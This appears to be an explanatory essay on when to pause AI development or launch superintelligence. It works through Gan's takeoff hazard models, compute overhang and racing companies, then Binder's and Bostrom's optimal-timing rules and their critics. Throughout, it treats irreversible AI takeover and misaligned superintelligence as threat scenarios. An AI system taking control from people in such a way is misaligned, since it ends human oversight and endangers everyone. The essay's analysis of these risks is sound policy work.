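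To lower the total risk, delay also has to reduce the area under the peak. If the ten years at 5 percent a year begin a decade later, the chance of catastrophe during them is still 39 percent, and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year during the wait raises the total to 40. If people use the decade to lower the peak by a fifth, or to shorten it from ten years to eight, the total falls to 34 percent. For someone who expects a later risk of 0.1 percent a century, that improvement over not waiting adds nearly 60 centuries to humanity's expected future, while the wait loses at most ten years. People alive today, who might die before a beneficial AI arrives, could reasonably give those ten years more weight.

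In this example, the work done during the wait needs to cut the peak by only about 2 percent to offset the background risk. The required cut is much larger once the world is on the peak because, as Gan points out, the hazard from existing systems continues during a pause, even though the hazard from training new ones stops.

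## Pausing during a dangerous takeoff

A pause during the peak can lower or raise the total risk, depending on how much danger is still ahead, how much comes from systems that already exist, and how fast people learn. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assigns numbers to all three for a very steep peak, using inputs mostly from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

In that example, companies working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This takeoff period carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent, with the United States still ahead of China. The caps would cut the cumulative hazard by 63 percent, from 1.386 to 0.511.

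These figures are judgments. The group calls itself "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty" and offers the numbers as examples, and Gan doesn't treat them as estimates either. His results follow from these judgments, so their decimal places don't reflect measured precision.

### An 18-month peak

Gan's hazard rate is the sum of state and step hazard, reduced by safety knowledge:

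h(t) = [δ(A) + k(A)v] × e^(−S)

As before, δ(A) is the state hazard at capability level A, k(A) is the step hazard per unit of advance, and v is the speed of progress. A runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. S, which earlier stood for the survival probability, is now the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.693 to S halves the hazard at every capability level from then on.

Progress in this scenario is 28 times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start, for two reasons. Computing power doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over the takeoff, and research speed grows with the square root of computing power. AI also makes research ten times as productive by the end. As a result, AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second.

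Gan also assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes from the second half of the scale, which covers the last three months. The hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, and at the final rate the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent. On this curve, the chance of catastrophe is 29 percent in the first 15 months and, if none occurs by then, 65 percent in the last three.

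### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose developers stop training stronger models for a month and then carry on exactly as they would have done. During the pause only the state hazard remains, at δ(A)e^(−S) a month. Call this w, the hazard of standing still. Meanwhile, safety researchers add an amount m to the stock of knowledge, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−m), or roughly 1 − m. If R is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the month of research removes about mR of it. The value of delay is therefore

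mR − w

At the start of the takeoff, R is the full 1.386 and w is only 0.00235. Gan sets m at 0.086, so a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The value of delay is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117. A one-month pause at that point would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 72 percent.

The following values come from Gan's formulas for a takeoff at full speed.

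| Month | Hazard rate per month | Cumulative hazard still ahead (R) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0047 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.010 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.035 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.18 | −0.126 |

The value of delay turns negative at month 15.9, when R is still about 0.93. That means a 60 percent chance of catastrophe over the next two months. Pausing then doesn't help, because a month of research would remove about 0.08 of the hazard ahead and a month with the existing systems would add about as much.

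A longer pause would not help either. Over a pause of D months, the hazard of standing still shrinks as knowledge grows, and the total saving is

(1 − e^(−mD))/m × (mR − w)

The first factor is always positive, so the length of the pause affects the size of the saving but not its sign. A 12-month pause counts as 7.48 months in this formula. Such a pause at the start of the takeoff saves 7.48 × 0.117, or 0.875, which lowers the cumulative hazard to 0.511 and the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent.

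Gan took the 40 percent from the AI Futures Project's figure for risk caps, assumed that a year's pause at the start would have the same effect, and calculated how productive safety research must be for that to hold. But the caps would slow development mainly near the end, and would also push companies towards closer monitoring and safer designs. The 8.3 percent could therefore be badly wrong even if the 40 percent is right.

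The date at which pausing stops helping depends on how fast people learn during the pause. Gan assumes that companies learn 2.16 times as fast as usual if they move their capability-research computing into safety research. The value of delay then starts at 0.255 and stays positive until month 16.7. If they instead use both their capability-research and safety computing to serve customers, they learn half as fast as usual, and pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

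The date when the value of pausing changes sign doesn't depend on the overall level of risk. Someone who thinks the risk at full speed is 25 percent, but accepts the rest of the scenario, should scale R and w down by the same factor. A month's pause at the start is then worth 0.024 instead of 0.117, and the sign still changes at month 15.9.

### Early or late

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late in the takeoff. It thinks haste is more dangerous then, and that extra time is more useful because the AIs are smart enough to help with alignment and governance. It therefore criticises a fixed limit on research computing, which adds most of the extra time at low capability levels.

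Gan tests the second of these reasons. In his comparison, companies pause for 12 months at some point in the takeoff, shift their research computing to safety work, and then resume the original path. Safety research may become three times as productive over the takeoff, and half of what people learn at the start may be useless by the end. He rescales the hazard so that the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent in every case.

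| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Pausing immediately is best in the first two cases. In the third, waiting two months lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. A late pause is clearly better only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then it improves the result by just 3.1 points.

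If knowledge keeps its value, rising research productivity alone doesn't justify delaying the pause, because a year of intensive research at the start already removes 89 percent of all later hazard. By month nine, capability has covered less than a fifth of the scale, so research is only about a fifth more productive and a year of it would remove 93 percent. That small improvement doesn't make up for nine months without the extra protection. If knowledge fades, an early pause leaves more hazard for a later one to remove.

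A threefold gain may be too cautious. In the same scenario, AI makes capability research ten times as productive, and someone who expects it to help safety research as much could use a tenfold gain in Gan's formula. If the full-speed hazard curve stays fixed and all knowledge is retained, the best time to start the pause is between months five and six, and waiting until then improves the result by little more than one point. If half the knowledge fades, the best start is around month ten, and the risk falls to about 21 percent instead of 30. The case for waiting is substantial under those assumptions, though the pause still begins well before the last three months.

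A slower takeoff also favours waiting to pause. When Gan stretches the full-speed takeoff to 36 months, pausing at once is still best if knowledge lasts. But if half of it fades and productivity triples, the best time to start the pause is month 26, which lowers the risk by 50 points instead of 44.

Gan's comparison leaves out the AI Futures Project's other reason for slowing down late, which is that haste is more dangerous then. He assumes that each step carries the same risk at any speed. If faster steps are riskier, slowing the last few months could make each step safer, whereas pausing and then returning to the old speed would not. The two sides are also closer on timing than the words "early" and "late" suggest. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI automates coding, which is month zero in Gan's model. Its members disagree about whether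 to start before that.

Much of the remaining dispute is about whether anyone who plans to pause late would actually do so. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* accepts that AI can help most with safety work late in development. But it argues that a developer at that point would be weighing a certain loss of profit against an uncertain disaster, and that this pressure would distort its judgment of the risk. The AI Futures Project lists a similar worry, that a government planning to wait might change its mind, or might not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has already passed more dangerous ones.

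A middle position is to stop once AIs are useful for safety research but before they are dangerous. Participants in the discussion of *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost* disagree about whether there will be such a point. One thinks there will, because AIs are improving at programming and mathematics faster than they are becoming misaligned or able to sabotage work covertly. Another replies that we can learn little from today's harmless AIs about an AI that could double the speed of alignment research. In Gan's terms, they disagree about whether m will rise before w.

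People can correct the mistake of stopping too early, but they may not get another chance if they stop too late. A reply to *An AI Slowdown Is Better Than a Pause* points out that very little effort has gone into theoretical alignment work, which may not need stronger AIs. If that work turns out to need them, developers can resume and increase capabilities slowly.

A rival country also changes the comparison. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a follower that starts six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. If the follower races, a risk cap that slows the leader late in the takeoff makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe more likely overall. The follower has time to catch up at high capability, so two countries operate the most dangerous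 systems instead of one.

A very late pause can still be fairly safe if the takeoff leading up to it is slow. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. In Gan's scenario, pausing at that level after an 18-month takeoff would carry a hazard of 0.60 a month, and a five-year pause would almost certainly end in catastrophe. If the takeoff lasted six years and researchers kept learning at the usual rate, the hazard would be about 0.006 a month, and the five-year pause would carry a risk of about 6 percent.

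### Compute overhang

The analysis so far assumes that developers resume at the speed they would have had without the pause, but they would probably keep buying chips while they waited, creating a compute overhang. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause quadruples the available computing power, which doubles the speed of research when it resumes. The AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder" and fears a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ends.

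Gan finds that an overhang can make a pause lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. If developers stop for the first 12 months of the takeoff, the wait adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028, to the cumulative hazard. Afterwards, the world moves through the more dangerous levels faster because of the extra computing power, and spending less time with each generation of systems subtracts 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, from 75 percent to just over 70.

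The pause adds time at the safest capability level and shortens the time at the most dangerous ones. The takeoff finishes only 5.2 months late, and AI crosses the second half of the capability scale in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. This trade gets worse the later the pause starts, because the frozen systems are more dangerous. A useless 12-month pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8, and starting it at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points.

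How much an early pause lowers the risk depends on Gan's assumption that faster steps are no riskier, which is ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms. If ζ is higher, the rapid catch-up makes each step more dangerous. With the hazard scaled so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, the useless pause at the start stops lowering the risk once ζ passes about 1.6. At ζ = 2, the faster steps add 0.288 to the cumulative hazard, more than the shorter exposure removes, so the pause raises the risk from 75 percent to about 78 percent.

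An overhang also does harm when safety research works well, because capabilities catch up quickly after the pause, leaving fewer months for learning. Gan puts the risk at 15 percent if companies do safety research during a year-long pause near the start and then return to their old pace, but at 20 percent if they afterward put the usual half of their enlarged computing power into capability research. To keep the old pace after a year's wait, they would have to cut that share to an eighth.

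*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes a related case against stopping completely. Nobody knows when the critical period will come, and a pause that ends before it may fail to lengthen it or could even shorten it. The essay recommends limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn more, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate. In Gan's scenario, an early pause shortens the critical period, but people enter it with an extra year of safety knowledge.

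An overhang also makes cheating faster in a pause between countries. In Gan's model with a rival, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a mutual pause to 5.74 months after two years, even though the capability gap stays the same. The leader then has less time to notice a secret advance and respond, so both countries must pay for closer monitoring. In his illustrative example, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after about 19 months. If both also commit to more safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last about 25 months, compared with the five years that Plan A's pause would last.

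### If the danger outlasts the takeoff

In Gan's main scenario, the hazard rate is 1.20 a month just before AI outperforms the top experts and zero just afterwards. His reason for the drop is that a system this capable, if people still control it, could help them align its successors. That may be true, but few people would expect the danger to disappear all at once.

He therefore tests a version in which the danger from operating the final system continues and then falls by 8.3 percent a month as safety research goes on. He scales the hazard so that the total risk at full speed is still 75 percent. In this version, about five sixths of the cumulative hazard comes after the takeoff.

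If the danger continues after the takeoff, a year's pause with safety research, started at the best moment, lowers the risk by 55.5 points, slightly more than the 54.8 points in the main scenario. Delay near the end of development becomes much more useful. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would let companies use only older models for AI research, which slows development mostly near the end. A version of this rule that uses a year of delay lowers the risk by 29.8 points if the danger continues, compared with 6.8 points in the main scenario.

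The value-of-delay formula explains the change. If the danger ends with the takeoff, R shrinks to zero as the end approaches, so new knowledge helps little. If the danger continues, R still includes everything that comes afterwards. At the moment of completion, pausing is as dangerous as having finished, because in both cases the world lives with the same system and researchers learn at the same rate. At the usual rate of learning, the value of delay therefore stays positive until it reaches zero at the end of the takeoff, instead of turning negative at month 15.9.

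### Who chooses the pace

A company that competes with others may not want a pause, even if it would lower everyone's risk. In Gan's racing model, each of three companies chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5.

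Let V be the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would save if every company slowed down. This differs from the earlier value of a pause, because here the companies slow down throughout the takeoff. When one of N companies delays alone, the hazard falls by only V/N. The company also gives up r, the cost of waiting a month for its profits, and κ(N − 1)π/N, the cost of its worse odds. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how strongly the odds depend on arriving first. The company accepts the delay only if V/N exceeds the sum of these costs, or

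V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three companies, r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the right side is about 0.083. If a common rule slows all the companies together, no company's odds change and the whole saving counts, so a month of delay is worthwhile whenever V exceeds r. A racing company therefore needs 33 times as much safety from each month of delay as the industry would under a common rule.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
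|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In all four rows, each company spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research. If a common rule also raised that share to 25 percent, the risk would be 4.1 percent. With the same safety requirement but no limit on speed, the companies would race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent.

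The first row is an input, since Gan chose κ so that racing companies would finish in 18 months. The model's result is the difference between that row and the others. Gan chooses the common rule to maximise the companies' combined expected profits, without counting the harm to anyone else. On these numbers, even companies that cared only about profit would prefer a takeoff lasting nearly six years, if all of them had to accept it. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8 percent.

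One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 percent to 35, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, the companies would therefore keep racing, though better safety work could still lower the risk.

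A domestic rule can't provide 69 months if a foreign rival needs only about a year to catch up. The last row of the table accounts for such a rival, and most of the benefit disappears. But that row keeps safety research at 5 percent. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates that raising it to 25 percent, with the takeoff still lasting 30 months, lowers the risk from 47 percent to about 16 percent.

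## Declining hazard and how long to wait

If the hazard is highest at the start, whether it helps to wait out the early years depends on what makes the hazard fall. Suppose an advanced AI carries a hazard of 4 percent a year when people first run it, and the hazard then falls at a rate of 10 percent a year. The cumulative hazard over all time is 0.04/0.1, or 0.4, so the probability that a catastrophe ever happens is 33 percent.

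If the hazard falls because researchers keep making the system safer, whether or not anyone is running it, people can avoid the most dangerous years by waiting. Starting ten years later cuts the cumulative hazard to 0.147 and the probability of catastrophe to 14 percent. If the hazard falls because developers fix the faults that users run into, leaving the system unused for ten years leaves every fault in place, and the probability is still 33 percent.

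### Safer by waiting and safer by use

Aircraft get safer in both ways. Engineers can improve a design for years before anyone flies it, but some faults appear only after many flights. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal split from fatigue. This test revealed the fault without putting anyone at risk, whereas keeping the Comets on the ground for two extra years would not have revealed it.

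Drugs are similar. Storing a pill doesn't make it safer, so companies test a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients, then on thousands. This limits the harm from common side effects but misses rare ones. If a side effect kills one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26 percent chance of including a death from it.

Small trials are less reassuring when a catastrophe can happen only once. Suppose developers run the AI at a tenth of full scale, and both the danger and the learning depend on how much it is used. The hazard starts a tenth as high but also falls a tenth as fast, so the cumulative hazard is still 0.4. To reduce it, developers have to make each failure easier to survive. If containment stops four out of five failures that would otherwise be catastrophic, and developers still learn as much from them, the cumulative hazard drops to 0.08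 and the probability of catastrophe to about 8 percent. The UK AI Security Institute took this kind of precaution when it decided to stop giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Nobody can learn from a launch that ends in permanent loss of control. Models of when to launch superintelligent AI therefore rely on risk that falls before the launch, while people wait. (A hazard can also merely seem to fall, if the most dangerous systems fail early and only the safer ones are left.)

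### Binder's rule

Waiting carries its own risk, because another catastrophe may come first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes Binder's (2021) minimal model of this choice. In this model, a successful launch ends all existential danger, a failed one ends humanity, and the only aim is to maximise the chance of success.

Let λ be the background risk per year and q the launch risk. If people launch after t years, the chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of a successful launch:

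W(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 − q)

One more year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a fraction λ. It also raises the second factor, 1 − q, by the amount that q falls. People should therefore keep waiting as long as

(yearly fall in q) / (1 − q) > λ

The left side is the proportional gain in launch safety. If q falls at a constant rate a, its yearly fall is aq. Setting aq/(1 − q) equal to λ and solving for q gives the risk at which to launch:

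q = λ/(a + λ)

With a at 10 percent and λ at 0.1 percent a year, waiting should end when the launch risk falls to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, the first year of waiting removes about 0.025 of cumulative hazard and adds 0.001, so the value of delay is 0.024. The risk takes 30 years to fall to 1 percent. Waiting until then gives a 96 percent chance of a good outcome, compared with 80 percent for launching today. The stopping point doesn't depend on the starting risk, so a world that starts at 50 percent should also wait until the risk reaches 1 percent, which takes 39 years.

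Slower safety progress raises the acceptable launch risk. If progress is 1 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 9 percent. With no progress, people should launch immediately even if the launch risk is 99 percent, because the constant background hazard makes catastrophe certain for a world that never launches. That conclusion doesn't hold if other dangers will fade. If the remaining cumulative background hazard is only 0.1, a world that never launches has a 90 percent chance of surviving for good, so a launch risk above 10 percent would make things worse.

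### Why people in danger accept more risk

A government that thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war might base the calculation on its own survival instead of humanity's. Its λ is then ten times as high, which makes each year of waiting ten times as dangerous, so with the same safety progress it should launch at a risk of 9 percent.

This can make good safety research dangerous. Suppose the launch risk is 12 percent, and researchers publish a technique that cuts it to 8 percent. The threatened government now launches at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk falls to 1 percent. Without the technique, and if nothing else changed, the government would have launched in less than three years, when the risk reached its threshold of 9 percent. That is slightly worse than launching at 8 percent, so publishing did no harm in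 this case. But if other countries would have used that time to negotiate a treaty that held everyone to 1 percent, publishing was a serious mistake.

### Bostrom's 97 percent

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to individual lives. The background hazard in his paper is mostly death from ageing and disease. He argues that launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, since everyone alive today will die without some medical revolution. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work.

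His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. After a successful launch, he assumes, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone immediately with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

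(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent.

That figure generously assumes that the medicine arrives immediately and reaches everybody, that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year, and that the only alternative is never to build superintelligence. If the launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. Bostrom told a commenter that the model is meant to show only that life expectancy goes up at any risk below 97 percent, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable.

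### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the launch risk while people wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m₁ the death rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which the launch risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk reaches

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Bostrom's rule is Binder's rule with the death rate as the background hazard. Bostrom subtracts m₁, the lower death rate people would still face after a launch, because waiting raises their death rate only by the difference between the two rates. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 19 percent. Binder's formula gives about 1 percent for nearly the same rate of progress and a background risk of 0.1 percent.

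The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column from its formula.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
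| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

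Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the launch risk both favour an early launch. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, a year's wait lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points, while about 2.5 percent of the people alive at the start die of other causes. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, waiting helps a great deal at first, but after little more than a year there is hardly any risk left to remove. The waits are longest at rates in between. For a risk that starts at 80 percent, the formula gives a maximum wait of about 20 years, when the risk falls by 2 or 3 percent a year.

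One commenter worried that people who reran the model every year would keep postponing the launch. In this version of the model they wouldn't, because the acceptable risk stays the same while the actual risk falls towards it. Bostrom worries about endless postponement for other reasons. People often put off an unpleasant risk when the day arrives, and whoever is in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

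### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom's first results depend heavily on years of life that are centuries away, and discounting reduces the weight of those years. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of present life, and today's life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97 percent to 44 percent.

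The optimal wait also gets longer, especially when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the optimal wait rises from zero to 29 years. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If it falls by 50 percent a year, the wait stays at 3.9 years, because such a short delay hardly changes the value of what comes after.

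If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the wait shrinks from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if life is ten times as good, the wait shrinks to 4.1. However good the later life is, the wait in this case never falls below about 3.5 years, because people still want to improve their chance of reaching that life. Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life gets no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5 percent to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, since impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

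Bostrom then assumes that people are cautious about gambling with their lives. He uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics, so that the value of a life rises with the 0.74th power of its discounted, quality-adjusted length. This lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. The assumed caution is fairly mild, since a person with these preferences would still accept a coin toss between immediate death and a life just over 2.5 times as long as the one they expect, with both lengths discounted and quality-adjusted.

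The risk is still high after the wait. In the cautious version, a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year is still 21 percent when people launch. If it falls by 1 percent a year, they launch after 4.4 years at a risk of 48 percent. If it falls by 50 percent a year, they wait until it is about 4 percent.

### Build quickly, then pause

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Before anyone has built AGI, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can study it in confinement and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easy problems.

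In one of his scenarios, the launch risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI is ready. It then falls at 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, at 25 percent for one year, at 5 percent for five years and at 2 percent from then on. The risk falls by almost half over the first 1.3 years with the finished system. The next table shows how long people should pause once AGI is ready, given the discounting, better lives and caution described above. The launch risk in the table is the risk today, before any of this progress.

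| AGI is ready | Launch risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 4 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| In 20 years | none | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Many of the pauses last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years because safety progress slows down at those points. Under Binder's rule, slower progress raises the acceptable risk, and the launch risk is often already below the new level.

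If people could also choose when to build AGI, hurrying would often be the best choice in the model. In the last row's world with a launch risk of 50 percent, 20 years of ordinary safety work and an 11-month pause would bring the risk down to about 10 percent. But if people could build AGI immediately, they would do better, on Bostrom's assumptions, to pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26 percent. The higher risk is worth taking because, at his death rate, about 40 percent of the people alive today would die during the 20 years. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building AGI quickly and then pausing before launch.

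The advice depends on keeping a finished AGI confined while researchers study it. If the AGI is dangerous even in the laboratory, or if closely related systems are already in use, a late pause adds hazard. Gan weighs this against the later hazard that the extra research removes. Bostrom tests a milder version of the added hazard by doubling the death rate once AGI is ready. If AGI is ready now and the launch risk is 20 percent, this change shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months. In another version, the launch date depends on safety tests.

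He also worries that real pauses could go wrong. One that comes too early may look pointless and discredit later ones. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, and a moratorium meant to be brief could become permanent. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. At present, that limits it to a few months. A commenter replied that several of these dangers come from pauses that fail, and that a successful international pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms.

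### Counting only people alive today

Much of the criticism is about the people Bostrom leaves out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the person-affecting view to planning for someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a small chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

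Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold this view all things considered. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each plausible moral theory gets some influence, and he thinks it useful to work out what each theory would recommend. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit current citizens than as if they count all possible future people equally. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but pointed out that this is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive has a good life.

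Even a small concern for future generations changes the results a great deal. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, their wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from 19 percent to 6 percent. They still expect to live another 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they chose the launch date that was best for themselves. Every case in the basic table where immediate launch was optimal becomes a delay of at least four years. If safety research achieves nothing, they give up those years of life expectancy without reducing the risk.

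The same commenter noticed that the simple model doesn't distinguish between a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people while the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the second option monstrous, but the first seems worse to anyone who cares about the future at all, because it probably leaves no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that his later models include some of what the simple one ignores, and that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected deaths are equal. His reply explains why someone might reject the mass killing, but not why they should accept the gamble.

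### Preferences and consent

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom leaves out much of what existing people want, including happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they understand. Kulveit said that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides when to operate without anyone asking the patient.

Bostrom replied that someone can work out the risks of an operation without taking the decision away from the patient. He thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because people who want a later launch for their children's sake may want an earlier one for their parents'. That argument works for the timing of a fairly safe launch, but less well when a failed launch would kill parents and children together, and it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that this wish belongs in the separate analysis he had put off.

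In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström thinks developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence, though he thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the rest is published.

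Häggström's most striking example, an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk, appears in Bostrom's basic table, but only where safety research makes no progress. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the recommendation for the same case changes to "never". The example is a fair criticism of the basic model but a poor guide to the later models.

Kulveit also expected people to cite the paper loosely in support of acceleration. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", and added in the next line that a pause might make sense at the very end. Bostrom himself writes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

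### Death as the background hazard

Waiting looks about 25 times as harmful when the background hazard is ordinary deaths rather than Binder's illustrative extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. Dying of cancer may be as bad for an individual as dying in an AI takeover, but the two are very different for humanity, because new generations replace people who die of old age. Bostrom notes that existing people also face intermediate dangers, such as a large nuclear war or a pandemic that kills most of them but from which humanity recovers. He told a commenter that even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace if people were safe both individually and collectively.

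Another problem is that Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. Human mortality rises with age, so most of the deaths come later. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Over the next few years, waiting therefore leads to less than a third as many deaths as his model assumes.

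This matters most for the short waits. When safety progress is 10 percent a year, putting a death rate of 0.75 percent into his formula lowers the acceptable launch risk from 19 percent to 6 percent. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, the justified wait then grows from eight months with the constant rate to about ten years, even after allowing for the gradual rise in the death rate as today's population ages. People still have 40 years left on average, so the change comes entirely from the shape of the mortality curve.

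Bostrom acknowledges that there are large differences between people behind the average. If safety progress is 10 percent a year, his constant-rate formula implies that someone with ten years left should accept a launch risk of 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should accept only 13 percent. Old, ill and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. The opposite view is that a life is complete at about 70, in which case an early launch mainly endangers the young. Bostrom rejects this, partly because in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

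### Longer lives without superintelligence

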